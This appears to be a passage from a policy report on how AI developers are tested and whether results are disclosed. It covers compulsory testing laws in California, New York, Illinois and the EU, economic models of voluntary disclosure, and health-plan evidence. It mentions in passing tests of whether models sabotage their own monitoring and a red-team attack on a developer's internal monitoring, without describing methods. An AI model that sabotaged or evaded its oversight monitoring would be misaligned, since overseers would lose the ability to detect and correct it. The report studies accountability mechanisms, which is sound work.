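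## The case for compulsory testing: taking the choice away from developers

Supporters of confidentiality and supporters of named results disagree about how Elm will react to the evaluator's terms, but both assume that Elm may refuse. If a law required all five developers to let an evaluator test their models, Elm would take part whether or not its 38% would be published. The evaluator would no longer need to promise confidentiality to get access, and lawmakers could decide what to publish on other grounds, such as whether the details would help criminals.

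Companies' record on voluntary commitments gives this position some support. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the White House since 2023, including a promise to let outsiders attack their models. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. Some companies may have kept promises without publishing proof. The study also had no comparison group of companies under a legal duty, so it can't show that compulsion would work better.

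Outside testing was also patchy a year later. In its winter 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of pre-release safety tests by outsiders for three of eight developers' leading models: Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise enough for the public to verify. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, does not meet that standard. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call promises outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, while Google and Meta did not.

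### Compulsory testing and compulsory publication

Governments can compel developers in at least three ways. A legal duty to be tested requires a developer to give an evaluator access or face a penalty. A condition lets the developer refuse but makes refusal expensive, for example by shutting it out of government contracts or a whole market. Medicare, the American public health insurer for older people, similarly pays hospitals less if they don't report quality data. A duty to publish makes a developer reveal results that already exist, but doesn't make it produce any.

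A regulator can make testing compulsory and still keep individual results confidential. Suppose it tests all five developers every year but publishes only their average score, 12%. Elm can't improve the average by dropping out, and the regulator knows which company to inspect first. But Elm's customers don't learn its score, so any improvement depends on what the regulator does with it. If the regulator does nothing, Elm is as well protected as it would be under a voluntary no-ranking promise.

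Compulsory publication without compulsory testing has the opposite weakness. Elm can comply by truthfully stating that no outsider has tested its model, while Alder, which paid for outside tests, must publish the results, good or bad.

### What current rules require

By December 2026, three American states and the European Union had adopted rules for the most advanced models. None of these rules requires a public comparison of developers.

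| Rule | Must outsiders examine the developer? | What the public gets | What the government gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Each developer's safety plan and summaries of its risk assessments | Incident reports and confidential summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | No | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California |
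| Illinois's SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Yes, in a yearly compliance audit from 2028 | As in California, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit | As in California, plus the redacted audit |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if the developer signs, with two exemptions | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | A report on each model, with detailed test results on request |
| US federal framework | No, at least officially | No results | Early access to models |

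The state laws place their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10^26 computing operations. Under California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must publish its plan for managing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. With each new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company that used no outside evaluators need only report that. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts these public reports with similar disclosures under the EU's AI Act, which go directly to regulators.

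California keeps some compulsory disclosures confidential. Companies normally send the state's emergency services office summaries every three months of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and these summaries are exempt from public-records requests. For serious incidents, the office publishes only anonymised, aggregate information. So the state requires companies to report some of the evidence that outsiders would find hardest to get, and keeps it confidential. But the summaries contain the companies' own assessments, which no outsider has to check.

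Companies may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted original for five years. These rules are stricter than the practice in METR's pilot, where the report noted only some of the redactions.

New York's law is very similar. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. It also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state until they have filed their ownership and contact details and paid a share of the cost of running the law. A company can meet these conditions for market access without passing any safety test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency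 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's financial services department will have broad power to make further rules.

Illinois goes further, with a law the governor signed on 6 July 2026 that DLA Piper (2026) describes as the first in any state to require third-party audits of AI models. But under the bill that the Illinois General Assembly passed, auditors check whether each company follows the law and its own safety plan, which they could do without sending the model any harmful requests. Because those plans differ, the audits won't compare how safe the companies' models are.

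Auditors in Illinois may read unredacted documents, but the company can require them to read on its premises, restrict their note-taking and bind them to confidentiality. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends the redacted copy to state officials and may keep the redactions even if they ask to see the report, so the officials may learn no more from an audit than the public does.

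The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) comes closest to compulsory outside testing. Companies that sign it must have qualified independent evaluators test any general-purpose model that could cause large-scale harm. A model is exempt if it is no riskier than a similar model the company can treat as a safe reference, or if the company looked for evaluators early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't find any who qualified. Evaluators who need confidential business information qualify only if they agree to protect it.

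Most of the results go to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that the office receives a report covering the outside evaluations before each release, and can ask for detailed results. Companies publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and can leave out sensitive commercial information. The code combines required testing with largely confidential results. Signing is optional, but the Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the AI Act.

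### Secret rules in Washington

The US government has a framework for reviewing powerful models before release, following an order President Trump signed in June 2026. Officials finished the framework on 1 August but did not publish it. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that the White House showed it to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to ask for its release.

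Critics of secret testing criteria argue that secrecy entrenches the biggest companies. A large developer that has read the criteria can prepare its model and paperwork to meet them, while a smaller one has to guess and may lose weeks if it guesses wrong. The advantage would be slight if the framework covered only models that smaller companies can't afford to build, but a company that hasn't seen the framework can't tell whether its models are covered.

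Attempts to obtain the document have mostly failed. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that a public-records request by the advocacy group Protect Democracy produced 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. The group's lead lawyer called such secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". In early November the administration was still refusing to release information, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

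The arguments for confidential results don't justify secret rules. The government could announce which models it reviews, how long a review takes and what counts as failure without revealing Elm's score or trade secrets, or the test questions.

It is also unclear how voluntary the framework is. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that under the June order, the government asks for access up to 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. After that, a developer might cooperate with a review mainly because it fears being forced to withdraw a model, whatever the government promises about publication.

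### Complying on paper

A developer forced to take part may do no more than it has to. According to an analysis of SB 53 for a California State Assembly committee, the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. They only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the result a "foundational but limited regulatory regime".

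Judging companies by their own plans can even reward low ambitions. Suppose Alder promises in its plan that its models will answer no more than 3% of harmful requests, while Elm allows up to 50%. If Alder's next model answers 4%, Alder has broken its plan and could be fined, while Elm passes its audit with a model that answers 38%. A reader who compared the two plans would see the difference, but one who saw only the audit summaries might well conclude that Elm was safer.

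The fines are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. In the earlier example, better safeguards cost $5 million, which is more than the maximum fine for a single repeat violation in New York or Illinois.

These are reasons to write stronger laws. A legislature could require the same test of every developer and set a pass mark, so that a company would gain nothing by promising little. The EU code already specifies some of what a serious test involves, such as giving evaluators the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and having them try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without robust outside verification, California may enforce its law only in fairly egregious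 cases. The group also helped lead the campaign to publish the federal framework.

### Finding competent testers

Regulators may not have the skill to run these tests, and there may be too few private evaluators to do it for them. An earlier version of California's SB 53, which a State Assembly committee analysed in July 2025, included annual third-party audits but delayed them until 2030 so that the "nascent industry of AI auditors" could grow. The final law includes no audits. Illinois plans to start its audits two years earlier than California would have. The EU code exempts companies that can't find an evaluator, which suggests that its drafters also expected a shortage.

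A state doesn't have to employ the testers itself, and a guaranteed market should encourage more people to enter the business. Illinois has companies hire and pay private auditors. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither side may have a financial interest in the other and that the fee can't depend on the audit's result. But the company still chooses its auditor every year, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could remove much of that temptation by assigning auditors to companies.

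The shortage of skill is a better argument against penalizing developers over a single crude test than against testing itself. A regulator could require access now, use the early results to improve the tests, and set a pass mark later.

### Developers out of reach

A law can't easily compel a company that does no business in the place that passed it, but New York's act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, so it applies to a foreign company that sells there. Most developers would lose far more by leaving New York, California or the EU than by declining a voluntary test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois, New York and California laws share a core template, which makes it easier for a company to comply with all three.

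Rules are harder to enforce for open-weight models. New York may struggle to collect a fine from a developer abroad, and a fine wouldn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Since evaluators can test these models without permission, compulsion matters mainly for making developers fix them.

The revenue threshold leaves another gap. If Elm earned $200 million a year, none of the three states would require it to publish a safety plan or a risk assessment, even if its model were the worst of the five. It would have to publish only basic facts about a new frontier model, such as its release date and intended uses. The laws also do not cover models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable they are. California's technology department must review these definitions every year from 2027.

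Federal politics could also undo the state laws. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois passed its law despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers. Illinois will accept compliance with equivalent federal rules instead, but only if those rules also require independent audits.

### Testing beyond the minimum

A duty to publish can discourage voluntary tests. Polinsky and Shavell argue that firms investigate less when they must reveal what they find. California's law creates a similar incentive because large developers must summarise the results of assessments they carry out under their safety plans. A developer that includes fewer assessments in its plan therefore has fewer bad results to publish.

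Lawmakers can limit the damage by requiring the most important tests, since Elm can't avoid learning about a flaw that a compulsory test finds. They can also let developers report the results of additional tests to a regulator in confidence. But no statute can list every useful test in advance. When a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, these state laws did not require Anthropic to allow it. Developers can still refuse such work under any of the current rules, and an evaluator who wants to do it must negotiate over what to publish.

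## Which developers stay silent when disclosure is voluntary

When developers can refuse a test or withhold the result, outsiders have to decide what to infer about those that publish nothing. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly in markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Their best-known result is that if buyers treat silence as bad news, all but the worst sellers will choose to disclose, a process called unravelling. If AI developers behaved this way, an evaluator could get nearly everyone's results published without promising confidentiality or relying on a law.

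Suppose a test gives each developer a safety score from 0 (worst) to 100 (best), and outsiders know only that scores are spread evenly over that range. Alder scores 90, Birch 70, Cedar 50, Dogwood 30 and Elm 15. Each wants outsiders to think its score is as high as possible. Outsiders assume a silent developer has the average score of the developers they expect to stay silent.

### How silence comes to mean the worst

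If nobody publishes, outsiders assume every developer scores 50. Alder, Birch and any other developer scoring above 50 can therefore gain by publishing. Once they have, the silent developers all score between 0 and 50, so outsiders assume they score 25, which gives Cedar and Dogwood a reason to publish. Outsiders then assume the rest score 12.5, so Elm publishes its 15. The next average is 6.25, and so on, until only a developer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

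Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the argument with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie but can be vague. If the seller says there are at least six apples, the buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty. Similarly, Elm would gain nothing by announcing that it had scored "at least 10", since outsiders would assume it had scored exactly 10. Grossman's seller is a monopolist whose customers each deal with it only once, so the result doesn't depend on competition or the hope of repeat business.

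Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can withhold data but can't misreport it. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best by revealing everything. In a second version, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's many findings. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. A developer that runs 30 safety tests and puts the best five in its launch announcement is in much the same position. A sceptical reader will assume the other 25 results were no better, but won't learn what they were.

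### What has to be true

Unravelling depends on several assumptions:

- The developer knows its score, and outsiders know that it does.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- Nobody can publish a false score.
- Outsiders know which result is missing, and treat its absence as bad news.
- The developer benefits from looking safe.

Grossman concluded that governments don't need to require disclosure if it is free. He added that the result fails when disclosure is costly and that readers should treat the policy advice with "extreme caution". Milgrom pointed out that the buyer must be able to detect withholding, which means checking the claim "I have reported everything I know."

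Outsiders also have to know what to ask for. Grossman suggests that disclosure laws are most useful when quality is so hard to define that buyers don't know what to ask. A company choosing a chatbot may know to ask how often it answers harmful requests. But if the company has never heard of tests for whether a model sabotages its own monitoring, it won't notice that Elm hasn't published results from one.

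### When publishing has a cost

Suppose that publishing, through staff time, legal risk or lost secrets, is as bad for every developer as losing 10 points. Let t be the score at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. Publishing is worth t − 10 to that developer, and silence is worth t/2, the average of all the scores between 0 and t. Setting t − 10 = t/2 gives t = 20. Developers above 20 publish, those below stay silent, and outsiders judge the silent ones at 10. In the Stanford lecture *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith traces this exception to unravelling back to Verrecchia's work in 1983 and Jovanovic's *Truthful Disclosure of Information* (1982).

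Elm stays silent because publishing its score of 15 would be worth only 5 after costs, while outsiders assume a silent developer scored about 10. That assumption slightly underrates Elm. It mainly benefits developers near the bottom, such as one that scores 2 and passes for a 10. A modest cost therefore lets only low scorers hide, and everyone still knows that a silent developer scored less than 20.

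The threshold for publishing is always twice the cost. If the cost is 30 points, everyone below 60 stays silent, and outsiders assume Cedar, Dogwood and Elm each score 30. If the cost is 50 points or more, nobody publishes. If it falls to 5 points, the threshold falls to 10 and Elm publishes. So an evaluator can get lower-scoring developers to publish by shortening tests or protecting trade secrets better, without hiding anyone's score.

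Smith notes that critics often object to the assumption that every developer faces the same cost. A low safety score might well bring lawsuits that a high one wouldn't. If developers below 50 faced a cost of 20 points instead of 10, the threshold would rise to 40 and Dogwood would also stay silent.

Jovanovic concluded that sellers disclose more than is good for society, and that governments should subsidise sales without disclosure. This conclusion has some support, because publishing mainly moves esteem from one developer to another. Outsiders' average judgement is 50 whether everyone publishes or nobody does, so developers as a group bear the cost of publishing and gain no esteem overall. But Jovanovic warned that the results seem to depend on special features of the model, especially the assumption that nobody can misrepresent quality. The conclusion is also more doubtful for AI safety,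 because a published score may help a government protect people who never bought the product.

### When some developers have no result to publish

A developer might be silent because it hasn't taken the test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't affect their company's future earnings. In Smith's explanation of the model, some managers have no information and can't prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and appear uninformed.

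Suppose 25 developers out of 100 have no result, and outsiders know the number but not the names. These 25 are no better or worse than the rest, so they would have averaged 50. Of the 75 with a result, a third (25) score below 33⅓ and average 16⅔. If these low scorers also stay silent, the whole silent group averages 33⅓, halfway between 50 and 16⅔. The threshold is therefore 33⅓, because a developer with exactly that score does equally well whether it publishes or stays silent.

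The general formula takes a little algebra. Let p be the share of developers with no result, and let x be the threshold as a fraction of the scale. The silent group contains a share p with an average of 1/2 and a share (1 − p)x with an average of x/2. The threshold equals the group's overall average:

x = [p/2 + (1 − p)x²/2] ÷ [p + (1 − p)x]

Multiplying out gives (1 − p)x² + 2px − p = 0. The positive solution is x = √p/(1 + √p), which is one third when p is one quarter.

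Elm benefits much more from this than from a cost of publishing. It scores 15, but outsiders judge it at 33. Dogwood gains 3 points. The developers with no result lose, because outsiders judge them at 33 too, although they would have averaged 50. Even if only 4% of developers have no result, the threshold below which developers stay silent is nearly 17, so Elm can still stay silent. The threshold never reaches 50, however large that share grows, so in this model a developer with an above-average score always publishes it.

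If an evaluator names the developers it has tested, even without releasing their scores, Elm can no longer pass for an untested developer, and outsiders can infer that it probably scored poorly. Keeping the list of participants confidential may therefore help low-scoring developers more than withholding any other information.

Outside evidence can also expose a developer that has withheld a result. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) considers what happens when investors learn bad news on their own and managers reply that things aren't as bad as feared. If tests of Elm's public product suggested a score of about 5, Elm might publish its actual score of 15 to correct the impression. But outsiders might then realise that Elm had withheld the result.

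### Deciding before or after seeing the score

In these examples, each developer sees its score before choosing whether to publish it. If developers instead had no idea how they would score and had to agree in advance to publish the result, Elm would be as likely to sign as Alder, and the published scores would fairly represent the field.

Developers have little reason to sign. One that signs can expect to publish a score of 50 on average. One that refuses is also judged at 50, because it doesn't know its score yet and so its refusal isn't evidence of a low one. Signing also brings a burden equivalent to losing 10 points, so every developer refuses. Smith similarly argues that, because disclosure to investors doesn't raise a firm's price on average, a firm would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. An evaluator that wants early commitments has to offer something besides reputation,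 such as help with finding faults, or work with a government that makes testing a condition of its contracts.

Letting developers withdraw after they see their results brings selection back. If the test is free, every developer the evaluator invites can sign up, look at its score, and then choose, as before, whether to disclose it. Suppose again that a quarter of all developers had no test, and that the evaluator keeps withdrawals secret. Developers that score below 33 leave. The published scores then average 67, although all the developers that took the test averaged 50. Elm is among those that leave, and outsiders can't distinguish it from a developer that the evaluator never invited. Some American health plans have stopped reporting their quality scores, and METR let companies leave its 2026 pilot silently.

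If the evaluator announces each withdrawal, leaving becomes a sign of bad results and the unravelling can start again. The signing date therefore matters less than the last date on which a developer can stop publication. Signing early also means little if the developer has already run similar tests on its model and has a good idea of the result. A developer would make a firmer commitment by promising to publish the results for a model it hasn't yet trained.

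Developers may also get to choose the test. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) study a seller who doesn't initially know the quality of its product and can pay for a test, then decide whether to reveal the result. In a later version of *Test Design*, they compare this to a doctoral student who submits a paper to a journal before looking for a job and mentions the journal's answer if it is encouraging. They find that when sellers choose the test, simple pass-fail tests are likely to dominate the market, and that a planner acting for society could better inform buyers by raising the standard. An evaluator hired by Elm may therefore set a pass mark too low to be much use to anyone else.

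### How a duty to publish can discourage testing

As described earlier, Polinsky and Shavell argued for confidentiality on the grounds that firms look for fewer flaws if they must reveal what they find. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) made the point in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* that, paradoxically, sellers decline to test only if disclosure is compulsory.

The paradox depends on whether outsiders believe a developer that claims to have no result. Suppose Cedar doesn't yet know its score and could test its model cheaply and in private. If publication is voluntary and Cedar says it hasn't tested, outsiders suspect that it has and is hiding a bad score, so Cedar may as well test and publish. But if the law requires developers to publish every result they have, and they obey it, silence proves that Cedar has no result. Outsiders then treat Cedar as if it had scored 50, and by not testing,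 Cedar avoids the risk of having to publish a 20.

As with Polinsky and Shavell's argument, the effect disappears when the test is compulsory or can be run without the developer's permission. It is also weak when testing is expensive or hard to hide, because outsiders would have believed Cedar anyway.

### Why broad grades can attract weaker developers

Certifiers often measure quality precisely and then publish only "pass" or "certified". Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, argue that this can leave the public better informed, because more firms apply when grades are broad. A weak firm that shares a grade with better ones looks better than it would if its exact score were published.

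Suppose again that scores are evenly spread and that developers take part only if doing so raises the score outsiders assume they have by at least 10 points. If the evaluator publishes exact scores, developers below 20 stay out. Suppose the evaluator instead publishes exact scores only for those above 20 and reports only a "pass" for anyone between 10 and 20. Harbaugh and Rasmusen call this an honours scheme. Outsiders take a pass to mean 15 and silence to mean 5. A pass therefore raises a developer's assumed score by 10 points, which is just enough for everyone above 10 to take part, including Elm.

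A pass doesn't make Elm look better than its score, because a pass is worth 15 and Elm scored 15. But a developer that scored 11 does benefit, so it joins. When developers like that leave the silent group, outsiders' opinion of the group drops from 10 to 5, which leads Elm to join.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen measure how well a scheme informs the public by the average squared gap between true quality and what outsiders believe it to be. The last column of this table shows the square root of that average, so it is in points on the scale.

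| Cost of taking part | What the evaluator publishes | Who stays out | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | Exact scores | Below 20 | 2.6 points |
| 10 points | "Pass" only, for 50 and above | Below 50 | 14.4 points |
| 10 points | Honours scheme | Below 10 | 1.3 points |
| 40 points | Exact scores | Below 80 | 20.7 points |
| 40 points | "Pass" only, for 50 and above | Below 50 | 14.4 points |
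| 40 points | Honours scheme | Below 40 | 10.3 points |

When scores are evenly spread, the honours scheme always informs the public better than exact scores do, but a plain pass does so only if taking part costs more than about 31 points. The results change when scores are uneven. In one of Harbaugh and Rasmusen's examples, where high quality is more common than low, exact scores attract nobody once the cost reaches a third of the scale, while a pass can still attract applicants at nearly twice that cost.

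Environmental labels fit this account. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary labels in OECD countries, and only five of them gave exact grades or more than a few levels. All five compulsory labels gave fine or exact grades. The US Federal Trade Commission tested energy labels and concluded that people learned most from exact running costs, which is evidence against the idea that voluntary labels are kept simple for shoppers. A certifier that needs a firm's consent has a reason to make its grades less exact.

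For AI, this supports broad grades for tests of unreleased models and internal systems, and exact scores for public products. It gives little support to de-identified or aggregate results. A pass attracts Elm only because outsiders can see Elm's name beside it. If the evaluator published only an average, Elm would bear the cost of taking part and get no credit for it. Broad grades also don't bring in the very worst developers. In the example with a cost of 10 points, a developer that scores 5 stays out under all three schemes. Quality is also fixed in the model, so the model can't show whether a developer that barely passes would try to do better.

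### Whether people read silence as bad news

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a simple laboratory game to test whether people are sceptical of silence. A sender with private information could reveal it or keep quiet, and a receiver then had to act. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what the senders had withheld.

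Jin and colleagues also asked both sides what they believed. Receivers acted in line with their beliefs, so their mistake was being too optimistic about what senders withheld rather than failing to act on their suspicions. Senders' predictions of how receivers would act were accurate on average and explained much of how much they withheld, so staying silent was evidently a sensible response to receivers' trust.

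A small minority of trusting customers is enough to protect low-scoring developers. Suppose that a quarter of AI customers (an invented figure) assume any silent developer would score 50, while the rest correctly judge it by the average of the silent group. Publishing is free, and every developer has a result. The threshold t is then a quarter of 50 plus three quarters of t/2, which gives t = 20. This is the same threshold as with a publishing cost of 10 points, but Elm does better because customers now rate the silent developers at 20 on average, when their true average is 10.

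Receivers were too trusting when they didn't get repeated feedback, which suggests that people might become more suspicious if they kept finding out what had been withheld. Customers of AI companies seldom find out, since a score that Elm withholds may never become public. The laboratory game also had no journalists or rivals to point out that a result was missing. An evaluator could help customers notice a missing result by printing "declined to take part" beside Elm's name instead of leaving Elm off the list.

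### A market with a few well-known developers

Unravelling can happen even with few developers, since Grossman's argument holds for a single seller. A small number probably helps, because readers can easily notice when one of five familiar names is missing from a table.

The type of test affects how readily outsiders believe that a developer has no result. A large developer can run a standard set of harmful requests in an afternoon, so nobody should believe that it doesn't know how its own model does. Smith similarly remarks that managers can hardly lack useful information about company earnings. However, few developers have had outsiders test their internal monitoring by attacking it, so a developer that reports no result may well not have one. Such tests also take more staff time and expose more of the developer's secrets. Silence should therefore be rarer, and more damaging to the developer,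 for tests of public products than for internal assessments, where evaluators most need the developer's consent.

Well-known developers also have reputations before they publish any results. *False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2017) shows that disclosing good news can look bad when the audience has its own information, because the weakest of those with good news have the most reason to boast. If customers already think highly of Alder, it may not bother to announce passing an easy test. Silence about good news can last when the standard is easy to meet or expectations are already high, but not when the standard is difficult enough. Outsiders can therefore infer little from Alder's silence about an easy test, though they can reasonably worry about its silence on a hard one.

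In a related result, Harbaugh and Rasmusen find that several letter grades can work better than a single pass mark if the public expects more of some firms than of others. Elm might take part to earn a "B", but Alder would do so only for an "A".

Rivalry among a few firms can also keep good results private. Hotz and Xiao show that a firm with a high-quality product may stay silent even when disclosure is free. In some markets, better-informed customers respond more strongly to price, so the firms compete harder on price and all earn less. If the developers Alder and Birch expected published safety scores to start a price war, both might prefer an evaluator that kept the scores confidential, so a preference for confidentiality wouldn't necessarily mean that a developer had a poor score.

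The assumption that developers benefit from looking safe is probably the one that fits AI least well. A developer whose customers don't care about harm to other people has no reason to publish a good score. Smith notes that Dye's p can also stand for managers who don't care about the share price. Similarly, if some developers don't care how safe they look, outsiders can't tell whether a silent one is hiding a bad score or is indifferent. The same doubt applies to the three developers for which the Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside pre-release tests.

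Smith cites research which found that managers forecast poor results more often than voluntary-disclosure models can explain, and suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they stay quiet. AI developers could have the same motives, so a developer that publishes an unflattering safety result hasn't necessarily miscalculated.

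## Do poor performers leave when results become public? Evidence from hospitals and health plans

In theory, low scorers stay silent when publishing is costly or when outsiders don't treat silence as bad news. In American health care, researchers can see how real organisations behave by comparing many that publish with many that don't. In 1998 the country had about 650 health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which are insurers that limit which doctors their patients can see. By comparison, METR's pilot in early 2026 covered four AI companies. Some health care programmes also switched from voluntary to compulsory reporting.

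Hospital outcomes such as deaths matter to everyone, but a hospital that takes sicker patients will usually lose more of them. Researchers correct for this with risk adjustment. *Measuring Hospital Performance Using Mortality Rates* explains that this method accounts for patients' age, other illnesses and severity, so that a hospital's rating doesn't depend on whom it treats. If a statistical model predicts that 6 of a hospital's 200 patients will die and 5 do, the hospital has done better than expected, even if a rival with healthier patients lost only 3. AI evaluators need this correction less because they can send every model the same requests.

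Poor performers may be missing from public results because publication drove them away or because they would never have joined. A small hospital, for instance, may have nobody to collect the data. If Elm took part while results were private and left when the evaluator started publishing names, it probably left because of the publication. If Elm has never let outsiders test its unreleased models, removing the names may not persuade it to join.

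### Health plans that stopped publishing

In the late 1990s, most HMOs could choose each year to publish their quality scores under their own names, submit them privately, or not submit them. Plans sent their scores, such as the share of eligible women who had had a mammogram, to the National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a nonprofit that also accredits health plans. A plan could forbid the NCQA to publish its scores and still qualify for accreditation.

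McCormick, Himmelstein and colleagues (2002), in *Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO's Subsequent Public Disclosure*, checked whether health plans that published their quality scores one year did so again the next. They telephoned plans that appeared to have withdrawn to ask whether they had merged, closed or changed names. Of the 329 plans that published in 1997, 161 (49%) stopped in 1998. Of the 292 that published in 1998, 67 (23%) stopped in 1999.

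Low scorers were much more likely to stop. McCormick and colleagues ranked the plans by their average position on nine measures and compared the bottom third with the top third. The odds of stopping were 3.6 times as high for the bottom third in the first year and 5.7 times as high in the second, after adjustment for how the plans collected data and organised their doctors. Odds are the number that stop divided by the number that continue. If 30% of the top third had stopped, for example, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that 61% of the bottom third did, which is about twice the share, not 3.6 times. The second estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 to 17.7, but even the lower end is a large effect.

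The differences in quality were also large. In 1997, plans in the top third for childhood immunisation had fully immunised 74.7% of their 13-year-olds on average, compared with 32.4% for plans in the bottom third.

Just over half of the plans that stopped publishing their scores still sent them to the NCQA. These plans had already collected the data, so cost can't explain their decision. They evidently objected to publication, since they still agreed to be measured. This is the best evidence from health care that publication itself makes poor performers withdraw, at least from public view.

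But the other plans that withdrew stopped submitting data altogether, even though the NCQA would have kept their scores private. Some may have found the data too expensive to collect, which might also explain why a few high scorers left.

The study has no comparison group of plans whose scores always stayed private, and nobody asked the executives why their plans withdrew. Some might have thought the comparison unfair, since not every plan's data were audited. But McCormick and colleagues had to use each plan's score from the year before it withdrew. A low scorer that had since improved would probably have wanted to publish, so the true link between poor results and withdrawal may be stronger than they found.

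The Harvard Crimson reported that the NCQA disputed the finding and called its system "effective". According to McCormick and colleagues, the NCQA took the better scores of plans that published as a sign that monitoring worked. But the published scores would also look better if the worst plans hid theirs. The total number of participants fell only from 329 to 292 because 130 new plans joined in 1998, so the change in the total understates how many plans dropped out.

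### Health plans with more rivals

A health plan may also avoid disclosure for business reasons. *Competition and disclosure incentives* (Jin, 2005) examined which of 901 HMOs applied for NCQA accreditation between 1991 and 1998. The NCQA published its decisions, including refusals. Applying cost $10,000, plus $20,000 to $90,000 in preparation. By the end of 1998, 36% of plans had valid accreditation or were seeking it, but those plans covered 69% of HMO patients.

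Jin found that a plan's decision to disclose depended on how many competitors it had, contrary to the simplest version of unravelling. Each additional competitor made a plan about 10% less likely to apply for the first time in any given period. Counties with many plans were more likely to have at least one applicant, but less likely to have every plan apply.

Jin argues that plans used disclosure to set themselves apart. If several rivals already advertise their accreditation, another plan may gain little by doing the same and may do better with customers who care more about price. Plans tended to make the same decision as their rivals when they had few of them and the opposite decision when they had many.

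Jin stresses that the pattern is a correlation. Plans that tend to disclose may also tend to choose counties with few competitors. Jin also didn't measure the quality of the plans that stayed silent, so the study doesn't show that they were worse or that publication drove them out. But the pattern fits the earlier point that a firm may stay silent for commercial reasons even if its score is good.

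### The Cleveland Clinic's withdrawal

In 1989 employers in Cleveland, Ohio, were frustrated by health costs that rose by more than 10% a year. With local hospitals and doctors, they started Cleveland Health Quality Choice, a voluntary programme to compare the quality of hospital care. Its director, Dwain Harper, describes it in *Cleveland's Five-Year Experience with Public Reporting of Hospital Quality Performance Measurements* (Harper, 1999). The programme covered 27 hospitals and was meant to help employers choose among them. The organisers also decided to issue a public report because they feared that a hospital with good results, or someone else, would give the private figures to the press, much as Alder might announce a good score after a private test.

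The first report, published in April 1993, covered death rates, length of stay, births by caesarean section and patient satisfaction. For several of these, the programme put each hospital in one of three bands: better than expected, as expected, or lower than expected. This is closer to named grades than to a ranking, though Harper complains that television often covered the report in 30 seconds, focusing on the best and worst hospitals.

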